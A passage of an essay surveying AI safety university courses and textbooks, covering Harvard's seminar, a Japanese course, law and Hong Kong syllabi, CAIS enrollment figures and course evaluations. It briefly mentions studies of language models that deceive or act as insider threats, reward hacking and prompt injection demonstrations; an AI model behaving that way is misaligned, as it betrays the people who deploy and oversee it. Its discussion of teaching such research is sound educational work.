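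Replications are also fairly easy to grade, since the staff can compare a student's graph with the published one. The twist was meant to stop students from just running a coding agent on the original paper's code. Rinberg warned that better AI tools might eventually make even replications with a twist too easy. Barak encouraged students to use AI as much as they could and expected more ambitious projects in return. A good graph therefore doesn't show how much of the work a student could have done alone.

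A different advantage of the weekly experiments was that students also presented failures. Barak thought hearing about these might be more useful to researchers than seeing only finished work. LessWrong's *CS 2881r* (2025) collects public write-ups from the class, including one by Valerio Pepe on further experiments with emergent misalignment. The experiment presentations were optional and didn't count toward the grade. In future, Rinberg would give students credit for them and clearer guidance.

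### What the students thought

The official evaluation from Harvard (2025) went to 65 students, of whom 44 responded and 35 rated the course overall. The scores run from 1 to 5.

| Question | Answers | Average | Department average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course overall | 35 | 4.43 | 3.99 |
| Materials | 34 | 4.41 | 4.13 |
| Assignments | 32 | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| Feedback on students' work | 32 | 3.59 | 3.68 |
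| Instructor overall | 29 | 4.55 | 4.40 |
| Instructor's accessibility outside class | 24 | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Usefulness of instructor's feedback | 16 | 3.94 | 4.37 |

These are good results for a new course, but the students had competed for places and were probably keener than an average class. The low scores for feedback matter more than in a lecture course, because students learn to do research partly by having someone point out their mistakes. Nine of the 32 who answered called the feedback fair or unsatisfactory. One wrote that groups never received detailed comments on either project, while others found the comments thorough.

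Of the 32 students who answered, 18 said the course had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much". As with ML Safety Scholars, there was no comparison group. Students reported working an average of about five and a half hours a week outside class. None found the course very difficult, and ten of 32 found it easy or very easy. Several wanted more technical lectures or problem sets. One called the class "Fake, but in an interesting way", and warned future students to expect more talk about machine learning than instruction in it.

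Many written complaints were about organization. Staff announced the final project late and sometimes changed requirements with less than a week's notice. One student asked for excerpts because some weeks had over 150 pages of reading. Another said that one teaching assistant had devised the assignments while Barak and the others were "rather tuned-out". Rinberg agreed that final projects should start earlier and that staff should share grading criteria in advance.

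The most serious criticism came from a student who wrote that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". The student wanted far more class discussion and more questioning of the guests, and thought that putting nearly every session on YouTube discouraged controversial opinions. Of 29 students, 27 said they were comfortable expressing views on controversial topics, but Rinberg found a "reasonably strong desire" in the feedback for more time to challenge speakers and contested claims.

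### Which social questions got a session

When planning the course, Barak intended to cover many ways that AI could go wrong, and Barak's *Call for suggestions* lists bias and surveillance among them. The July announcement still listed surveillance and mentioned privacy as a possible reason to make models "unlearn" information, but it no longer included bias. In the final schedule, one class covered surveillance, autonomous weapons and the risk that AI could escalate a conflict. Neither fairness nor privacy had a session.

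Content policies, economic effects and emotional reliance each had their own session. The economics class covered which jobs AI might replace, its effect on productivity, and inequality. Stanford's CS120 also had a class on AI and mental health that fall. Students followed up on some of these subjects in their projects. One group reproduced a study of chatbots that reinforce users' delusions and found that the best of three remedies reduced this reinforcement by 47%. Another tested five models on drafting legal complaints for people without a lawyer. The models invented between 5% and more than 30% of the case law they relied on.

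Fairness and privacy may have come up in the classes on content policy and surveillance, but none of the 19 project summaries describes testing whether a model treats groups of people equally or protects their personal data. The replication format would suit fairness well, since students could repeat a published bias test on a newer model and see whether the result had changed.

One student, who enrolled with an interest in algorithmic bias, environmental damage and data privacy, said the course helped clarify how technical research relates to such concerns. Another complained that Barak often mentioned critics of AI's effect on the climate, and partly disagreed with them, but never held a class discussion on the subject.

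### Barak's job at OpenAI

Barak divides his time between Harvard and OpenAI, where he works on alignment. The syllabus discloses this as a potential conflict of interest and invites students to raise concerns with him, other staff or the university. It also encourages students to use AI from several companies. Barak adds that he would be delighted if graduates went to work on safety for OpenAI's competitors.

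About a month into the course, Barak wrote that he wasn't sure how well he was handling his conflict of interest. He knew OpenAI's methods best and found it easier to get speakers from there. A commenter was surprised, because other AI safety programs had found speakers from across the field, and suggested more cold emails. Barak replied with a list of seven confirmed speakers from outside OpenAI. He also wanted each class to build on the earlier ones, and he had a better idea of which OpenAI colleagues would fit.

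Rinberg's article drew a grantmaker's offer to help other universities run the seminar, as well as a sharper objection. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI openly discusses developing AI capable of recursive self-improvement, which the commenter considered extremely dangerous. The commenter feared that courses close to the company would dismiss this danger and concentrate on short-term harms that could embarrass AI developers. Another commenter thought the connection to OpenAI was acceptable if Barak made clear that many reasonable people consider the AI companies' behavior highly irresponsible, but was more worried that people with stronger concerns about safety rarely get the chance to teach such courses.

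The seminar spent a whole class on recursive self-improvement. Judging by their titles, the readings were mostly about whether it would happen and how fast, and less about whether companies should attempt it.

Six of the ten guests on the syllabus came from outside OpenAI, but the only guests in the classes on content policy and economics were OpenAI employees. Someone who helps write a company's content policy can explain it better than an outsider, but is badly placed to judge how much say the company should have over what people can ask. An economist at an AI company has a similar problem when discussing job losses. A critic in either class would have helped more than another technical speaker from a rival company.

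Barak's position also attracted students. In *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, Jay, Natalia and Atticus explain why they enrolled. Jay, who helped run Harvard's student AI safety group, mentions Barak's expertise in the industry. In several evaluations, students praised the seminar's insight into current debates inside AI companies.

### The 2026 course

Barak taught the seminar again in fall 2026. The lecture notes on Windows on Theory (2026) show that two academic economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, spoke in the economics class instead of OpenAI's chief economist. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is now a prominent critic of the company, spoke about recursive self-improvement. These choices partly address the complaints about industry influence.

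The class on recursive self-improvement also moved up from the sixth week to the fourth. Carlini returned, this time to cover AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. John Schulman, who had written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* with Carlini and Hendrycks, gave a class on grading and reward hacking.

On October 22 the researcher Nathan Lambert spoke about open models, including those whose trained weights anyone can download and run. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) asks who should control such a powerful technology and whether open platforms can be controlled at all. The 2024 textbook raises the same tradeoff between misuse and concentrated power. Fairness and privacy were again missing from the titles of these first classes.

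## Courses for mixed and non-technical classes, 2024 to 2026

From about 2024, instructors in Japan, Hong Kong and the United States designed AI safety courses for people who might never have trained a model, and CAIS shortened its textbook for an online audience. Barak's students at Harvard had to reproduce an experiment before they could enroll, but a teacher can't require that of a class that mixes doctoral students with exchange undergraduates, or of a class of law students.

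### A survey of nine programs

The best documented of these courses is a seven-week class at a private science and engineering university in Japan. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) describe the class and the survey of other courses that led to it. They define AI safety education as teaching students to recognize common ways that AI systems fail, plan simple tests for these failures and propose practical remedies. They treat AI ethics as a separate, complementary subject.

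The survey covered public syllabi and course pages for six programs outside Japan and three in Japan. The university courses abroad tended to have the same three parts. Students first learn how machine learning and generative models (which produce text or images) work. They then study safety concepts such as robustness, interpretability and alignment, and finally do some evaluation by designing tests, analyzing failures and suggesting remedies.

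Tan and colleagues also rated how much technical practice each program requires, such as attacking a model, auditing it for bias or replicating a paper.

| Program | Emphasis | Technical practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, CS120 | Technical safety | Yes |
| Princeton, COS 597Q | Technical alignment | Limited |
| UC Berkeley, student-led introduction | Basics, light hands-on work | Yes |
| Carnegie Mellon, 15-783 | Trustworthy ML | Yes |
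| MIT, Ethics for Engineers | Ethics and governance | Limited |
| BlueDot Impact (online courses) | Alignment or governance | Partial |
| University of Tokyo, AI and Social Justice | Ethics and social justice | Limited |
| University of Tsukuba, Human-Centered AI | Human-centered AI | Limited or varies |
| Tokyo and Kyoto workshops | Governance and philosophy | Limited |

The survey is illustrative by its own description, and some of its ratings are doubtful. Princeton's seminar is rated "limited" for practice, although the accompanying text credits it with coding projects that replicate or extend safety papers. CS120 is rated "yes", which is supposed to mean that practice is required and substantial, but its students could pass with a literature review, without ever attacking a model.

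Tan and colleagues conclude that Japanese courses lean toward ethics and general literacy and offer less practice in testing. The University of Tokyo's course, for example, covers hiring, policing, health care and decolonizing AI through lectures, workshops and a short paper. But most of the foreign courses on the list are about safety or trustworthy ML, while the Japanese ones are about ethics, human-centered AI or governance. The one foreign ethics course, at MIT, was also rated "limited". The ratings may therefore reflect a course's subject more than its country. The survey could also easily have missed a robustness class in a Japanese computer science department.

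### Planning a test without running it

The Japanese course had 35 students in 2024, divided into seven groups. It was meant for master's and doctoral students in science and engineering, but exchange students could also enroll, including undergraduates. The class met for three and a half hours on each of seven Wednesday mornings. A typical session had 100 minutes of lectures or guest talks, then an hour of group work on an assigned topic, then half an hour of quick presentations and questions from other students.

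The first two weeks covered machine learning, from overfitting to generative models. In the third week, a guest explained how to build a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, and students got an overview of alignment. The fourth week included midterm presentations and a talk on corrigibility, which means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down.

The fifth week covered outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that developers have chosen the right goal to train for, and inner alignment means that the model has learned that goal. The boat race was an outer alignment failure, and the mouse that ran to the corner instead of the cheese was an inner one. The sixth week covered evaluation tools, governance and artificial general intelligence, and the groups presented their final projects in the seventh.

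Students wrote no code. For the midterm, each group chose a failure such as hallucination, in which a model gives a confident but false answer, and outlined the risk, some possible tests and one or two remedies. The final project was a fuller plan, with a report of more than two pages. Students had to identify who might be harmed, choose suitable tests, define success in advance and justify the proposed remedy.

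Students can learn quite a lot from such a plan. For example, a university might want a chatbot to answer exchange students' questions about visas. If the chatbot invents a deadline, a student could lose the right to stay in the country. A group proposes to ask it 100 questions whose answers the visa office has checked, and to approve it if its error rate is below 1%. A classmate could work out without a computer that even 100 correct answers would be too few, because the group would need about 300 in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. If they also wanted to know whether the chatbot served Vietnamese speakers as well as English speakers, they would need enough questions in each language, because a good average can hide poor results in one language.

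Other problems appear only when someone runs the test. The chatbot might answer a question correctly but get it wrong when a student rewords it, or two graders might disagree about whether a vague answer counts as an error. Tan and colleagues asked in their survey whether courses teach students to "plan and run evaluations". Students in their own course only planned them, so it would probably get a "limited" or "partial" on their scale.

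The weekly plan includes little ethics. Privacy is one of the learning objectives, and a group could choose a biased hiring model for its project, but no session is specifically about fairness or privacy. There is no session on jobs either, although Tan and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 58% of students in Japan named unemployment as their moral concern about AI, compared with 6% for discrimination and 4% for loss of privacy.

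Attendance counted for 20% of the grade, the midterm presentation for 30% and the final presentation and report for 50%. Both of the larger assignments were group work, so the grades are weak evidence of what any one student could do. The instructors noticed that a few students took little part when groups shared their work.

### What 19 answers can show

At the end of the course, 19 of the 35 students answered the university's anonymous, voluntary questionnaire and rated how well they had achieved three learning goals.

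| Goal | Sufficiently | Somewhat | Neutral | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML fundamentals | 13 (68.4%) | 3 (15.8%) | 1 (5.3%) | 0 | 2 (10.5%) |
| Range of applications | 10 (52.6%) | 6 (31.6%) | 1 (5.3%) | 0 | 2 (10.5%) |
| Ethics and safety reasoning | 11 (57.9%) | 5 (26.3%) | 1 (5.3%) | 0 | 2 (10.5%) |

Sixteen of the 19 were satisfied with the course, and 15 said that they had taken an active part.

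Nearly half the class didn't respond, so the results for the whole class are uncertain. On ethics and safety reasoning, 16 students said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal, which is 84% of those who answered but 46% of the class. If everyone who didn't respond had agreed, the class figure would be 91%. The share of the class who felt they had not achieved the goal at all could be anywhere from 6% to 51%. The extremes are unlikely, but students who have lost interest in a course are often the least likely to fill out a form about it. ML Safety Scholars avoided this problem among its graduates by requiring them to complete the survey to receive their last payment.

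Without a test at the start, the answers also can't show how much anyone learned. A doctoral student who had already trained neural networks could truthfully give the top rating for ML fundamentals without learning anything new. Students may also misjudge themselves. Someone who has only heard of prompt injection may feel more confident about preventing it than someone who has tried.

Tan and colleagues point out that students were about as confident in safety reasoning as in their knowledge of ML, and suggest that alternating lectures with group analysis helped. That may be right, but people who enjoy a course also tend to rate everything about it highly. So few students responded that the gap between 68.4% and 57.9% amounts to two people.

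The same two students may have answered "not at all" each time. Tan and colleagues suggest three reasons for low ratings: some students began with little knowledge of machine learning, the schedule was compressed, and a few students had expected to write code. Students may also have misread the scale. Only one student gave the lowest rating for satisfaction and nobody gave the second lowest, so at least one student who reported achieving nothing was not dissatisfied with the course.

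The written comments are more useful for improving the class. Several students wanted coding or a demonstration, and others thought there were too many guest talks. The instructors plan to add short preparatory videos with a quiz, live demonstrations of five to eight minutes (such as a prompt injection) and clearer roles in discussions. They would also invite fewer guests and use the time to work through one case from start to finish. The demonstrations seem especially worthwhile, because they would let students see a test produce an unexpected result without setting up any software.

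One group later turned its project into a peer-reviewed paper for a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. The paper is better evidence of ability than a questionnaire, but it comes from one group of seven, and the group's members may already have had research experience.

Tan and colleagues call the design "both feasible and effective". The evidence supports "feasible", but they acknowledge that they gave no quizzes before and after the course and did not grade the reports blind. They plan to add tests at the start and end and to review students' work more systematically. They could give students an unfamiliar failure to analyze in the first week and a similar one in the last, then have someone grade the answers without knowing which week they came from. That would measure a change in skill, but they would need a comparison class to show that the course caused it.

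### Policy memos for law students

Law students need experiments less, because lawyers work mainly through argument. *A template syllabus*, an undated open casebook on the risks of AI, offers law schools a 16-week course that requires no knowledge of AI. Its contact is Kevin Frazier, now at the University of Texas School of Law. Students first study the possibly catastrophic consequences of developing AI without adequate laws, then specific threats, and finally what the law can do about them.

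A project on one short- or long-term risk makes up 60% of the grade. Students review the literature (15%), write a memo to a particular official who could act on their proposal (30%) and give a ten-minute pitch (15%). Another 25% comes from "threat exercises", in which students work out what makes a threat more likely, who could change that and how, what legal basis and obstacles there are, and how to get those people to act.

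The same steps work for present harms and for catastrophes. For the healthcare algorithm that underestimated how sick Black patients were, one factor is that hospitals may buy such a program without checking its errors for each group. A regulator could require an audit before purchase, possibly under discrimination law, but the seller's trade secrets would be an obstacle. For an engineered pathogen, one factor is that a supplier of synthetic DNA may not screen its orders. A legislature could make screening compulsory, but buyers might turn to suppliers abroad. A student who did both exercises would see that the legal work is similar, even though the amount of evidence and the possible damage are very different.

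Requiring students to name an official is useful because it is easy to write that "society" should do something. The grading is weaker at testing whether the danger is real. Accuracy counts in the memo, but classmates score the pitch partly on persuasiveness, and nobody has to argue the other side, whereas two students did in each of Henderson's debates at Princeton. The casebook is also meant to interest more young professionals in working on AI safety, and an instructor with that aim may be less inclined to assign a strong argument for doubting the risk.

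Instructors can add one because the casebook is on H2O, a platform where they can change the sections, shorten the course and publish their own versions. This is valuable because the subject changes fast and old chapters need replacing. The 2024 textbook's license doesn't let teachers distribute an altered copy without permission.

### From biased scores to human survival

The University of Hong Kong includes AI safety in its Common Core, a general-education program. *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence* describes a course by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, with 24 hours of lectures and 12 of tutorials. The course has no exam. Case analyses, issue papers, a design proposal and a group presentation each count for 20% of the grade, and a reflective journal and tutorial discussion each count for 10%.

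| Unit | Required reading |
|---|---|
| Philosophy of risk | An encyclopedia article on risk |
| Alignment | Stuart Russell on "human-compatible" AI |
| Existing capabilities | Three reports on models that deceive or defy people |
| Beneficial AI and machine ethics | ProPublica's "Machine Bias"; papers on moral uncertainty and social choice |
| Catastrophic risk | Two philosophy papers |
| Governance | The AI Now Institute on the power of technology companies |

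The unit pairs "Machine Bias", the investigation of COMPAS, with readings that suit it well. A paper on moral uncertainty can help one person choose between conflicting measures of fairness. Social choice theory is about how a group should choose, for example when 100 residents rank the three measures that a court's program might have to meet.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
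|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Statistical parity | Calibration | Equalized odds |
| 35 | Equalized odds | Calibration | Statistical parity |
| 25 | Calibration | Equalized odds | Statistical parity |

If only first choices count, statistical parity wins with 40 votes and calibration comes last. But 60 residents prefer calibration to statistical parity, and 65 prefer it to equalized odds, so calibration would win a two-way vote against either. Asking the public doesn't settle which measure is fair until someone also chooses a voting rule.

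The unit on existing capabilities is more lopsided. All three readings, from Anthropic and Apollo Research, are about deception or other misconduct by language models, such as a model that acts as an "insider threat" to the company using it. Researchers usually produce this behavior in artificial situations designed to bring it out. These experiments are important, but a student who is new to AI and reads nothing else on current abilities may get a distorted idea of how models usually behave. An article on how well a chatbot summarizes documents, and how often it makes things up, would help.

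Goldstein wrote one of the two readings on catastrophe, *AI Survival Stories*, with Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne. The paper starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each "survival story" is a way for one premise to be false. Technical barriers or a ban might stop AI from becoming so powerful. If it does become that powerful, the systems might have harmless goals, or people might be able to reliably detect and shut down the dangerous ones. This structure helps beginners because they can say exactly which step they doubt. Angelou's 2023 philosophy course had no week for that kind of disagreement.

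The governance reading also comes from writers whose main subject is not existential risk. Still, the course description opens by stating as fact that AI could cause a catastrophe, and none of the four learning outcomes mentions fairness.

Goldstein probably borrowed part of the plan from the 2024 textbook, but it isn't among the required readings. One unit is called "Beneficial AI and Machine Ethics", the exact title of the textbook's chapter 6, which also covers COMPAS and moral uncertainty. The learning outcomes include "safety engineering and complex systems", the subjects of chapters 4 and 5, though none of the required readings is mainly about either. The other unit titles are too general to indicate a source.

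### The textbook in three modules

CAIS's own course for beginners, *Introduction to AI Safety*, by contrast keeps the textbook's account of risk but has no module on ethics. Hendrycks describes the course, which is free on Coursera, as an "abridged and updated" version of the book. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced it as new on October 13, 2026. The AI Safety Newsletter comes out about every two weeks, and the September 29 issue doesn't list the course among its main topics, so the course probably opened between those dates.

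| Module | Closest textbook chapters |
|---|---|
| What AI can do today and what drives its progress | 2. Artificial Intelligence Fundamentals |
| Major risks from AI | 1. Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks; perhaps 3. Single-Agent Safety |
| Governance strategies | 8. Governance |

Four of the eight chapters have no module of their own: safety engineering, complex systems, machine ethics and collective action. Some of this material would fit easily under risks. Competition between companies, for example, is the subject of chapter 7 and also one of the four sources of catastrophe in chapter 1. Fairness, wellbeing and moral uncertainty have a less obvious place, and the title no longer includes the words "Ethics" and "Society".

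The book's website already gave ethics little prominence. The site includes the question of how people can make sure that AI is used ethically, but its six key topics for the full course, which range from deep learning to international treaties, don't mention fairness, wellbeing or machine ethics.

A short course has to leave things out. Unlike the textbook, the Coursera course starts with what AI can do, which is better for beginners because it gives them some basis for judging the risks. The update was also necessary, because a 2024 description of AI's abilities would badly mislead someone in late 2026.

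The drawback is that students may learn how to govern AI without asking what it should be used for. Who should have access to powerful models, for instance, is a question of justice as well as safety. An instructor who uses the modules in class could add "Machine Bias" and one of the textbook's sections on fairness or wellbeing.

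## Who took the courses and who teaches from the textbook

Before the Coursera course, CAIS taught its material online to cohorts of students who started and finished together. CAIS has released a few participation figures, the latest from mid-2025.

| Date | Program | People | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Introduction to ML Safety*, two cohorts | About 100 | CAIS, in its annual review |
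| July to October 2024 | First online course based on the textbook | 240 | CAIS, in its annual review |
| By June 27, 2025 | All textbook cohorts up to then | Over 500 | A CAIS program manager |
| Summer 2025 | Textbook cohort | Not announced | |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Textbook cohort | Not announced | |
| From fall 2026 | Coursera course | Not announced | |

The first two figures come from *AISN #28* (2023) and *AISN #45* (2024), newsletters in which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reviewed the year's work and asked readers for donations. The third comes from *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (Smith, 2025), a message recommending the book to other researchers. CAIS counted its own students each time and had a reason to want the numbers to look good, but they are modest and none is implausible.

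Smith's total covers only the textbook course, so it excludes the 100 people in the ML Safety cohorts. More than 260 people must have joined the textbook course after the first cohort. If they all joined in spring 2025, that cohort was slightly larger than the first. But Smith was writing at the end of June and may have counted people who were just starting the summer cohort. In that case, the spring and summer cohorts could have averaged as few as 130 people each.

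### Enrolling and finishing

None of these figures is clearly a count of people who completed a course. In the 2023 review, CAIS wrote that its ML Safety cohorts had "onboarded" about 100 people. It used the same word for researchers who got access to its computing cluster, so it probably meant people who started.

The only CAIS program with a known completion rate is ML Safety Scholars in 2022, which 63 of 104 students (61%) finished. At that rate, about 145 of the 240 people in the first textbook course would have finished. The true number could be lower, because the Scholars received a stipend and most wouldn't have taken part without one. It could be higher, because the expected workload for the textbook course has been about five hours a week, compared with 30 to 40 for ML Safety Scholars.

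CAIS awards a certificate to everyone who completes the textbook course, so it should be able to work out how many people have finished.

Participants spend the last four weeks on a project. *Featured Projects*, a page on the textbook's website, lists eight of these from the spring and summer of 2025, each by a different person. At least eight people therefore finished a project, though the actual number could be much higher.

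The projects give some idea of what students took from the course. One was about adversarial attacks, and another about detecting when an attacker takes control of a group of AI agents. Others covered the possible centralization of computing power in China and ways for insiders to help make AI safe. One tested how well models make ethical decisions over long simulated scenarios. Neither fairness nor privacy appears in any of the eight titles, but CAIS picked these projects as the best, and other students may have chosen different subjects.

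Any future enrollment figure for the Coursera course will need more caution than the cohort figures, because people had to apply for the cohorts, while anyone can sign up for a free Coursera course and never open it.

### Recruitment through academic mailing lists

*Skill up in ML for AI safety with the Intro to ML* describes the 2023 cohorts of CAIS's eight-week course as a good fit for people with a background in machine learning who wanted a career in safety research.

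CAIS has advertised the textbook course much more widely. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, a message sent to the European Political Science Association's mailing list on October 3, 2025, Edson (2025) argued that military and economic uses of AI could upset the balance of power between countries, and that political scientists were well placed to help. The free course lasted 13 weeks, but applications closed a week after the message.

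This kind of recruitment could fix a weakness of the 2022 program, which CAIS had advertised mainly to people already interested in effective altruism or AI safety. Teaching political scientists who have never visited effective altruism or AI safety forums would better show whether the material persuades newcomers. But CAIS would need to ask participants for their views both before and after the course.

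Edson was looking for students, while Smith's message also offered lecture slides and other materials to teachers. Smith posted it to an online group for researchers who study social choice and AI. The group's website recorded 15 views, which probably leaves out members who read the message by email. The only reply came from the researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote "If we're sharing free books" and recommended his own free book about training models with human feedback.

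### Confirmed use in classrooms

It is much harder to find universities that teach from the textbook than people who have taken CAIS's own courses.

**Required text.** CAIS bases its online course on the book. There is no confirmed case of a university course that requires it.

There is no confirmed case of a university course listing the textbook as optional reading either. The closest is Simon Goldstein's course in Hong Kong, which has a unit with the same title as one of the book's chapters but doesn't include the book in its required readings.

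*Courses Textbooks*, a self-study page from a student AI safety group, recommends the book to people who want a more structured way to learn. The page also lists BlueDot Impact's courses, the ARENA technical training program and another free textbook, the AI Safety Atlas.

CAIS designed its ML Safety course, which includes lectures, readings and homework, partly so that professors could teach it, according to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*. No university is confirmed to have taught a class from the lectures. The confirmed users are CAIS's own programs and freeCodeCamp, which turned the lectures into a video course.

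Professors may use either one without leaving a public record. Many universities keep syllabi behind a login, and a professor who sends students a link to a free PDF leaves no bookstore order to count. The true number of courses is probably above zero, but if the book had become a standard text, more public syllabi would probably mention it.

Praise for Hendrycks's textbook is poor evidence that courses use it, and library records are not much better. Boaz Barak endorsed the book but built his own Harvard seminar mainly around guest talks, research papers and experiments. The Directory of Open Access Books lists the textbook with a free download, and libraries can copy such records into their catalogs in bulk, whether or not anyone on campus has asked for the book.

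For comparison, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which publishes the AI Safety Atlas, offers instructor guides and certificates that carry its name. Its website links to courses at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver and at ENS in Paris. These links are weaker evidence of teaching use than a syllabus, but they give readers a place to check.

CeSIA also says that more than 550 students a year use the Atlas in specialized training programs, and attributes this to the book's merit. The total seems to combine 250 students a year in one program with 300 in a single quarter of 2025 in another, so it isn't really an annual figure. Like CAIS, CeSIA was promoting its own book. If both sets of numbers are roughly right, the two textbooks have reached audiences of similar size, mostly outside ordinary degree programs.

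### Why a professor might not use a free textbook

Students can read Hendrycks's book online or listen to it on Spotify, so price doesn't keep instructors from using it. The slides and quizzes also save an instructor weeks of preparation.

Expertise may be a larger obstacle. The instructors who know the most about AI safety have the least need for a textbook. Lamparth, Henderson and Fioretto assembled their own reading lists from research papers, which they could change every year. A professor new to the subject would benefit more from the book but would have to teach neural networks, accident models, game theory and moral philosophy in a single term, and few people are comfortable with all four. A philosopher could more easily borrow the ethics chapter, or an engineer the safety engineering chapter, but students would then lose the connections between subjects that are the book's main attraction.

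Computer science degrees also have little room for the material. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Northeastern University, summarizes the 2023 curriculum guidelines of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing. The guidelines recommend 12 of a degree's 270 core hours for AI, divided among five subjects, one of which is applications and social impact. An equal share for that subject would be 2.4 hours, which is hardly enough for one chapter of a 495-page book.

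A new degree would have more room, but Muzny and colleagues write that approval can take one to two years, and suggest this is one reason universities more often add an AI concentration to an existing degree. A single new course is usually quicker to approve, and a professor can often add a few readings to an existing course without approval. Long delays are a problem for a book about AI, since a department that chose the 2024 textbook for a degree opening in 2026 would start with an outdated account of what AI can do.

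At the end of 2023, the Center for AI Safety expected an academic press to publish the textbook early the next year, but the print edition came out in December 2024. The free online version was available months earlier, so a professor who didn't need printed copies could have started teaching from it sooner.

### The scale of AI ethics teaching

Muzny and colleagues also counted undergraduate AI programs, which helps show how small CAIS's courses are. They used software to search the websites of 569 US institutions, which together produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates, and checked the results by hand. In April 2026, 249 of the institutions (44%) had at least one undergraduate AI program. The number of AI majors they found rose from 62 to 73 in about three months.

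| Program | Number with full requirements online | Require an AI ethics course |
|---|---|---|
| AI majors | 66 | 25 (37.9%) |
| AI minors | 87 | 21 (24.1%) |

The survey counts programs, not students, so its figures can't be compared directly with CAIS's. But if each of the 46 programs with an ethics requirement had only 20 new students a year, together they would teach AI ethics to 920 people a year, compared with just over 500 in roughly the first year of CAIS's textbook course. The gap is probably much larger, because the survey covers only programs in computing departments, and students can also take AI ethics as an elective or in a philosophy or law department.

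Specialized AI degrees had few graduates in their early years. Muzny and colleagues cite a Stanford report that found 104 students graduating with bachelor's degrees in AI, from 19 US universities, as of 2023. CAIS's first textbook course had more than twice as many participants, though its 65 part-time hours are much less study than a degree requires.

The survey classifies courses by type and doesn't cover what they teach about ethics, so some of the required courses may include catastrophic risk. Garrett and colleagues studied ethics syllabi in 2020 and found that about one in four included a topic on the future of AI. The publisher recommends the 2024 textbook for AI ethics courses. These 46 programs are an obvious place to try it, alongside other readings on present harms.

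### Funding for copies of Harvard's seminar

The subject can also spread when universities copy a whole course. After Roy Rinberg published *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, invited faculty and graduate students at research universities to apply to run a version of the course. The grantmaker wrote that the organization "may be able to help with administrative costs" but did not name an amount.

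The seminar's direct costs were low. Barak offered each group about $50 for its midterm replication and up to $500 for its final project, so the roughly 23 final projects cost at most about $11,500 in total.

Staff time is harder to replace. Rinberg stressed how much work the course had been. Most groups chose to discuss their projects with him because he was the teaching assistant most committed to AI safety, so he had to keep meetings short. A university with money but nobody that committed to AI safety on its staff would struggle to give students useful advice.

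Rinberg has shared the assignments, the grading criteria and a long list of project ideas, which makes the course easier to copy. The lectures are on YouTube. He expects later versions to take less effort because the structure already exists, and he thinks the course could work well without famous guests. He is less sure that it would suit undergraduates, because the staff relied on students to care more about learning than about grades and to put up with vague instructions.

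By the time he wrote the article, Rinberg had begun talking with people who wanted to start similar courses, but he didn't name their universities.
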